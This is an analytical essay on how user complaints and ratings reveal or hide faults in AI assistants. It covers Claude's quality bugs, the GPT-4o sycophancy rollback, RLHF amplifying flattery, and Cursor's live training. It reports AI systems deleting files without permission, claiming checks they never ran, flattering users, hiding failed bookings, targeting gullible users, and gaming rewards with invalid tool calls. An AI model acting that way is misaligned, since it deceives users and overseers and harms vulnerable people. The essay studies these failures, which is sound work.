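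Arena reports that alignment has improved from one generation of models to the next, but even the best models still delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran. It named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. In the early standings that IT之家 described, several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The order was quite different in the Coding Index six weeks later, where Claude models took the first three places, but the two lists cover different tasks and partly different model versions.

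An average of 3,300 sessions per model is enough to find common failures but not to tell models apart on rare ones. If an agent deletes files without permission in about 33 of those sessions, its measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. False alarms could also inflate such a low rate considerably, as they can with praise in chat logs.

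## Claude's quality bugs: complaints as an early warning

Agent Arena turns complaints into a score, which is fair only if the feedback on each model is comparable. Complaints can serve as an early warning under a much weaker condition. If the share of dissatisfied users who complain is steady, a sudden jump in complaints suggests that something has changed, even if the company doesn't know what that share is. Anthropic has published two accounts of faults in Claude that users noticed and its own tests missed.

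### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

| Bug | Began | Models | Share of requests | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
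| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 4 to 12 September |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long conversations. It was minor until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again. Some people therefore got many poor answers in a row, while others saw nothing wrong.

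The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next words. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work one time and fail the next, so a user who reported a bad answer might not have been able to reproduce it.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such a recovery would pass a test that checks only the final result, but the user still experiences the mistake. The company also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the routing error occurred. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so a thumbs-down or a bug report could give them evidence that was missing from a public complaint.

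The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation. Later ones described different symptoms on different platforms, which did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load change. More specific reports were useful, such as complaints about Opus 3 that matched the word-selection bug. Anthropic added that model to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, on 12 September, eight days after the fix for Haiku 3.5.

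### Setting the alarm

Suppose a company normally gets 200 complaints per 100,000 sessions. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is about its square root:

√200 ≈ 14

A count of 214 is unremarkable, but 260 is 60 above normal, or more than four standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 36,000 periods, which is about once a century for a company that handles 100,000 sessions a day.

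A lower threshold catches smaller problems but causes more false alarms. At 228, two standard deviations above normal, the alarm would go off by chance about ten times a year. A team that watched 20 models and platforms separately, with equally sensitive alarms, would have about 200 false alarms a year to investigate.

The same arithmetic suggests why the first Claude bug was hard to see. Suppose users complain in 0.2% of normal sessions and 2% of faulty ones. A fault in 0.8% of sessions adds about 14 complaints, which is just one standard deviation. A fault in 16% adds 288, and nobody could miss it. (Anthropic's percentages are for requests, not sessions, and the 16% was for a single hour.)

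Counting complaints by theme can reveal a small fault sooner than counting the total. If one user per 100,000 sessions normally reports foreign characters in an English answer, ten such reports in the same number of sessions are a clear warning, even though total complaints rise only from 200 to 209. This requires sorting the comments as they arrive.

Real complaint counts vary more than the square-root rule suggests. If 50 users each complain four times, the total is still 200, but the standard deviation is about 28, and 260 is only about two standard deviations above normal. Sticky routing would cause the same kind of clustering. A company can reduce the problem by counting each user once and basing the threshold on how much past counts varied.

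A slow decline in quality can fail to trigger the alarm. If complaints start at 200 a week and grow by 3% each week, a company that compares them only with the previous week could mistake each rise for chance, even though the count reaches 269 after ten weeks. Comparing them with a fixed earlier period as well would catch this. No threshold helps when users enjoy the fault, as many did when GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025.

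### The same rise from other causes

Even a rise too large to be chance doesn't prove that the product got worse. In this invented example, four events each raise the count from 200 to 260.

| Event | Calculation | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 disappointing sessions × 2% | 200 |
| A bug | 13,000 disappointing sessions × 2% | 260 |
| A widely shared post encourages people to complain | 10,000 disappointing sessions × 2.6% | 260 |
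| A more critical group of users joins | 80,000 sessions × 0.2% + 20,000 × 0.5% | 260 |
| A feedback button becomes easier to find | 100 written complaints + 160 clicks (previously 100) | 260 |

Only the bug makes the product worse, although the new users may have found a real weakness that nobody had needed to mention before.

A company can check for the last two causes fairly easily, by counting only complaints from long-standing users and by keeping the old button for a random tenth of users. The effect of a post is harder to remove. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people on X, GitHub and Reddit swapping anecdotes and test results in April 2026 to work out why Claude seemed worse. In one widely shared GitHub post, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD called Claude untrustworthy for complex engineering. Readers of such a post may report faults they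 would otherwise have ignored, or blame the model for their own mistakes.

The best protection is to leave a random group of users on the previous version. Both groups can read the same posts, so a difference in their complaint rates suggests that the new version is the cause. This comparison would not reveal a fault on servers that both groups share. To find one, the company would have to compare complaints by server.

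### Claude Code in spring 2026

The April complaints did turn out to have real causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traces them to three changes in the product:

- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had found the delays so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
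- **26 March:** A change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, instead cleared it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **16 April:** A new instruction told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

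InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw differed widely depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. As in 2025, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the March bug from engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

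The first change also shows a risk of responding to complaints one at a time. Complaints about delays led Anthropic to reduce the effort, which led to complaints about intelligence. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it more visible, so their behaviour alone would have suggested that they were content. Their feedback persuaded the company to change it back.

According to Anthropic, the bug that made Claude forgetful probably also used up people's usage limits faster. A system that grouped complaints by theme would have separated "forgetful" from "my limit ran out". Grouping them by start date and software version might have linked the two.

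Anthropic was already counting signs of frustration. Source code it accidentally leaked on 31 March included a list of phrases, such as "wtf" and "this sucks", that lead Claude Code to record a user's message as negative. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, the tool's creator, confirmed that the company plots the results on a dashboard as one sign of whether people are having a good experience. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the independent developer Alex Kim said that matching phrases costs almost nothing, whereas using a language model on so many messages would be expensive. He described the count as a way to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases.

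A phrase list misses most complaints, but it can still work as an alarm if the share it misses stays constant, though a less sensitive one. If the list catches a quarter of complaints, a rise from 200 to 260 complaints appears as a rise from 50 to 65, which is only about two standard deviations. Anthropic didn't mention the dashboard in its April account, so it is unclear whether the count rose in March.

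Frustration also weakly predicts that a particular user will leave. In the Google study, Nam and colleagues compared developers' average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. Users with more negative messages were less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15.

Tibo and the Codex Team (2025) investigated reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, they found no single large fault that explained the reports. They attributed them to a mixture of smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged.

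### One developer's choice of words

A developer's own logs cover some of the same weeks. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 Claude Code sessions from four projects and compare the periods before and after 8 March. The rates for positive and negative words in the table are calculated from the published totals.

| | Before 8 March | From 8 March |
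|---|---|---|
| Prompts with signs of frustration | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| "Great", per 1,000 words | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| "Please", per 1,000 words | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| "Stop", per 1,000 words | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Positive words, per 1,000 words | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Negative words, per 1,000 words | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Positive words for each negative word | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The 32% collapse in sentiment that the analysis reports in the last row combines a fall of about 17% in positive words with a rise of about 19% in negative ones. Some of the more dramatic figures come from very few words. For example, the reported 642% rise in "simplest", which the developer used to criticise lazy fixes, is an increase from about 4 uses to about 18.

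The rise in frustrated prompts is too large to be chance, and it began within days of the cut in default effort. But the developer was also increasing the number of sessions run at once, from between one and three to ten or more, across more projects. Supervising that many agents could have made the developer more irritable even if each agent worked as well as before.

One count in the analysis has a problem similar to that of the changed button. A script that detects Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The developer wrote the script in response to those behaviours and added each phrase it looks for after a specific incident, so the lack of earlier detections is weak evidence that Claude had never behaved this way.

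The analysis attributed the decline in quality to a reduction in Claude's reasoning and linked it to a new setting that hid the reasoning from users. Cherny, replying on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, said that this setting changed only the display and that Claude had probably misread the logs because of it. He pointed instead to two other changes. Since February the model had determined how long it thought, and in March Anthropic had lowered the default effort. Cherny had an interest in defending the product, but Anthropic later acknowledged that lowering the effort had been a mistake. The developer seems to have been right that something had changed but at least partly wrong about the cause, and complaints can't be expected to be much more accurate than that.

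### Public posts about 50 agents

Outsiders can't see a company's complaint logs, but they can read public posts. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, April 2026) rates 50 agents using benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and the health of each agent's software project. To measure sentiment, it takes posts from sites such as Bluesky, Reddit and Hacker News, and averages the scores that four programs give each post for tone. On 200 posts that the researchers had labelled, the average score matched their label 89% of the time.

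To check the ratings against external data, the researchers combined only the benchmark and sentiment scores, weighted at about 64% and 36%. They compared the result with three measures of adoption for the 35 agents that had public code on GitHub.

| Measure of adoption | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow | 0.52 |
| Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow | 0.49 |
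| Installations in the code editor VS Code | 0.44 |

Leaving out adoption and project health was sensible, because both include GitHub data and would inevitably have correlated with stars. The installation figure is the weakest of the three, because 24 of the 35 agents had no recorded installations.

Benchmarks alone had a correlation of 0.40 with stars, and sentiment alone had 0.31, so public posts may add something that benchmarks miss. But with only 35 agents, the true correlation behind the 0.52 could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.7, and the improvement over benchmarks alone could be due to chance.

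The test also measures popularity rather than quality. People may star a project because it is free, famous or promising, and they may post questions on Stack Overflow because a tool is confusing. An agent could do well on all three measures and still make frequent mistakes. Good work probably attracts users, but people may also speak well of a tool because everyone around them uses it.

Across all 50 agents, sentiment had a correlation of −0.29 with AgentPulse's adoption score. Gao and colleagues suggest that popular tools attract more criticism. They report that the correlation was slightly positive when they tracked only 36 agents, so it depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. People who post differ from users in general, and 43.5% of the texts came from Bluesky.

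An average can also hide a specific weakness. The coding agent Devin had moderate sentiment overall but scored −0.12 for reliability, while Claude Code scored +0.07 and Cline, another coding agent, scored +0.10. That matters to someone choosing an agent to run unattended, though a tone score doesn't measure how often Devin failed.

AgentPulse collects posts continuously, so it could in principle serve as a public warning system. But its weighting makes it sensitive to viral complaints. A post with 1,000 likes and replies counts six times as much as one with none, although the cap prevents a single post from dominating. Gao and colleagues did not test whether sentiment falls when an agent gets worse. The dates in Anthropic's two accounts would allow a direct test of whether sentiment in posts about Claude fell after each fault began and recovered after each fix.

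## GPT-4o in April 2025: ratings that rewarded agreement

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can worsen a fault that users enjoy. That probably happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

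*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying exchange in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

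### The evidence before the launch

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data, changes to memory, and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

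OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding it in check. OpenAI said user ratings can sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from OpenAI's teams, who examined the update's components and blamed the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI retrained the model with only the thumbs signal removed, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

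Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The doubts came from people who had talked to the model at length. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

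OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It launched the GPT-4o update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said launching it was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

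The previous version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries date to late March, had a milder form of the same fault. They report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were an early warning, but a program that sorted them into praise and complaints would have counted them as praise.

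### Why the A/B test looked good

The A/B test partly counted thumbs-up clicks, which the new reward signal also used. A model that has learned to earn those clicks should do better on the test whether or not its answers have improved. The test could confirm that the training had worked as designed, but it was weak evidence that users were better off.

In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy the first compliment but find the tenth irritating. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

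Measuring how often people return would help detect flattery that they grow tired of, but not necessarily flattery that they come to depend on. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some users came back daily for many hours. This measure would count those daily users among the most satisfied.

An overall average can also hide where the approval comes from. Suppose an update raises the approval rate by 1 percentage point in the 90% of conversations that are about work or facts, and by 20 points in the 10% where people ask for personal advice. The overall rate rises by 2.9 points, which looks like a modest general improvement. A breakdown by topic would show the 20-point jump and give someone a reason to read those conversations. The software developer Willison quotes results that Anthropic published in 2026 from a classifier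 that detects sycophancy. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

The testers' impressions could not show how common the fault was. Some testers will also probably dislike any change to a familiar product, so a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything.

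But the impressions were specific enough to test. According to the Times, the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed it. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

### What OpenAI changed

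OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and explain the known limitations of each update. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback.

In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and in the fixed test, the drop in the average score has the same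 weakness as the A/B test in April. The figures from real users are somewhat better evidence because they come from a random sample of answers.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. So the company still had a reason to make its chatbot more agreeable.

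OpenAI has since cancelled a launch because of a model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI promised in 2025 to make this kind of decision, though that promise may not have influenced the cancellation.

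### How a rating can change which answer wins

In this invented example, a user writes, "My food truck made money in July, so I'm putting all my savings into a second one. Good plan, right?" The model could answer candidly, pointing out that one good month is little evidence and asking about winter sales, or it could flatter the user by calling the plan bold and smart.

A quality signal gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. A second signal predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down, and gives them 0.30 and 0.90. The total reward is:

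reward = quality + w × predicted rating

Here w is the weight on the rating. The flattering answer wins if its advantage on ratings outweighs its disadvantage on quality:

w × (0.90 − 0.30) > 0.80 − 0.60

This is true for any w above one third. The candid answer still scores higher on the quality signal by the same margin, but that margin no longer decides the outcome.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training pushes a model towards higher rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to:

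(probability of y before training) × e^(β × reward of y)

A larger β means stronger training. The last two columns of the table apply this to a model that gave the flattering answer 20% of the time before training.

| Weight on rating | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | Flattering answers after weak training (β = 5) | After strong training (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8% | 0.5% |
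| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 29% | 65% |

With a weight of 0.2 on the rating, the flattering answer still scores lower, but it becomes more common than it would be without the rating. At 0.5, the flattering answer leads by only 0.10, but strong training makes it a large majority of the answers.

Ratings can also improve the result. If the quality signal missed a broken link, thumbs-down ratings could correct for that. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-down carries the same weight whether the user has spotted a real fault or merely dislikes being corrected.

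Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, writing more answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so optimising a reward doesn't always increase sycophancy.

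They also suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because the raters may believe the mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this, but thumbs ratings in a chatbot always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to prevent training from increasing agreement. In the last row of the table, it would be 0.10, which would keep the share of flattering answers at 20%. This method requires a program that can reliably recognise such agreement, and a model might learn to express it in ways the program misses.

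Meta has tested different weights on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then compared three versions of a model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more "Love" reactions, respectively, than the version with a weight of 0.

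In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, both versions scored lower on the paper's own measures of helpfulness and safety, although it describes both qualities as maintained. The loss in helpfulness grew with the weight placed on the "Love" reaction. The 28% increase in "Love" reactions was also small in absolute terms, roughly three more for every 10,000 messages, because only about 0.1% of messages receive one. With too much weight on the reaction, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often used the reaction to end a conversation warmly.

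### Simulated users who could be swayed

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extreme version of the problem. Its main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small and is now old, but the researchers controlled exactly what the users would reward, which was not the case in the GPT-4o incident.

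Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model being trained talked to simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made the model more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write replies like those in the second.

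The simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit, and it learned to do so in every setting.

| Setting | What tended to raise the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Asking whether to do something risky | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
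| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training and mostly behaved well. It also appeared in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. Notes about these users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the habit with these users but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

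The way training selects examples helps explain how so few users could have this effect. If the 2% rated harmful replies higher than anyone else rated good ones, and training kept the top-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of all conversations, those users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. An average over all users would barely show the harm, and the people affected would be among those clicking thumbs-up.

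The model could also identify users who could be swayed without the word "gullible". In a follow-up where half of the users could be swayed, it learned to distinguish them from the rest by whether their notes suggested they liked red or blue. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to rely on the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of the users who could be swayed and 20% of the others.

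Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into each round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the behaviour was harmful
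- a list of written principles
- a five-point harm scale, with a strict cut-off
- the general question again, but with the removed conversations used as examples of what to avoid

The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

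Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users could be swayed, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's. Mixing in safety examples improved scores on these tests, but the harmful behaviour continued. Such tests use general prompts that rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

No real people took part, and some of the settings were artificial. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who did something risky always had a good experience. The results show what training on ratings like these can do, but not how often real users give such ratings. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users in this way.

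### Cursor's training on live reactions

The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' reactions and has published two ways in which the model cheated. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates the agent. Daily Dose of DS, an online course, dates it to March 2026.

Cursor gives users a version of its Composer model, records how they respond and turns the responses into rewards. It then retrains the model, checks the result for serious regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Because it uses real users, it avoids the errors that simulated users introduce.

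In an A/B test, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The second figure measures pushback, much like the labels in SWE-chat. The account doesn't give the original rates or a margin of error. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which could have reduced complaints even if the code was no better.

One trick Composer learned was to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed requests to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a call, so the agent avoided the penalty for failing. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the agent succeeds at only 20% of such tasks. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures, which made a real attempt the better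 choice.

The other trick is harder to tell apart from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Asking is right when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't discourage the agent from asking too often. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. If Cursor had looked only at dissatisfied messages about edits, the model might have seemed to be improving.

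A fall in activity can also be an improvement. Cursor had earlier used a similar method on Tab, its autocomplete feature. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users would have accepted roughly the same number of suggestions while seeing fewer unwanted ones. The acceptance rate alone could not have shown this, because a model can raise it by making only the safest suggestions.

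Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating in live use than on a benchmark, because people with work to do are less likely to accept the results. They write that if the reward accurately measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The argument is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user's task undone, but less convincing for faults that users can't see, such as the security flaws in vibe-coded projects.

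## A writing assistant that helped more and was rated lower

Users can miss benefits as well as faults. An October study from Microsoft Research, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), tested a writing assistant that improved people's work but got lower ratings than the ordinary version.

The researchers recruited 297 Americans online and had each of them write two documents with AI help. One was a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other was a brief for a client planning hybrid work. Everyone had a chat panel connected to GPT-5.3 beside an editable document. For the first document, 153 randomly chosen people also had to go through a planning stage:

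1. The user typed a request.
2. A panel asked what message the document should convey, who would read it, what the reader should do afterwards, what its main aim was and how much detail it needed.
3. A second panel, generated from those answers, offered ways to analyse the problem, a structure and points to consider. The user could edit these or ask for others.
4. The AI used the user's choices to write a draft.

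The other 144 people had the same chat and document without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second document, so that task tested whether the planning habit carried over.

Right after the first document, everyone answered "How helpful did you find the AI tool?" on a scale from 1 to 5. At that point, nobody had tried the other version, and a memory test was three days away.

| | With planning panels | Ordinary chat |
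|---|---|---|
| Quality of first document (1–4) | 2.99 | 2.90 |
| Quality of second document (1–4) | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| Detail in prompts for second document (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Remembered first topic after three days | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Remembered second topic after three days | 54.4% | 38.0% |
| Minutes spent on first document | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Workload, first document (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 3.78 | 4.09 |
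| **Helpfulness (1–5)** | **4.40** | **4.77** |

### How large the benefit was

GPT-5.4 scored the documents on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument and whether the plan was feasible. Headings and other formatting affected its scores in a first pass, and the planning group used more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting and scored every document again. The planning group then scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the first document and 0.21 higher on the second. A gap of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen document from the planning group would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time.

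People who rated 107 of the documents saw a much bigger difference, more than 0.4 points on the four-point scale in both tasks. They read the documents with formatting intact, which may have favored the planning group. On feasibility, they rated that group 1.2 points higher in the first task, while GPT-5.4's ratings of the same documents showed almost no difference. The evidence that planning helped is therefore fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

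A language model scored people's later prompts from 0 to 3 on each of 13 features, such as naming the audience or putting the steps in order. In the planning group, 37% just pasted in the task description and got zero, compared with 44% of the others. Without those people, the averages would be about 22.8 and 19.7, so the planning group also wrote more detailed prompts when they wrote their own.

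The memory result is weaker. Only 159 people came back for the test, about half of each group. They had to name the topic of each document, and an answer counted even if they mixed up the order. With about 80 people in each group, the true gap for the first topic could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 34 percentage points. Remembering a document's topic also shows little about how well someone understood the document.

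The lower helpfulness rating is unlikely to be due to chance. The published margin of error implies a drop of roughly half a standard deviation, which is larger than the quality gain GPT-5.4 measured. A company that chose between the two versions by their ratings would have dropped the planning panels.

### Approval for conversations that may weaken judgement

Ratings can also be high when the help may leave someone worse off. In a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They defined three ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's own judgement:

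- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms something false or doubtful, such as a user's suspicion that the government is following them.
- **Distorted values:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, for example whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

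A smaller model first removed irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5 rated each type as absent, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard because a model could meet it while rating many mild cases as moderate.

Distortion of beliefs was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

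These figures measure the potential for harm, and signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% the user had taken an action that did not fit their values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The real rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

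Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations for which users had submitted feedback. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. A high approval rate is therefore no evidence that such conversations are safe. The comparison doesn't show that the harmful element caused the higher ratings, because flagged conversations are more often about personal matters, and people may click thumbs-up more readily after a personal conversation than after a failed attempt to fix code.

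### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the subject. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done in the conflict.

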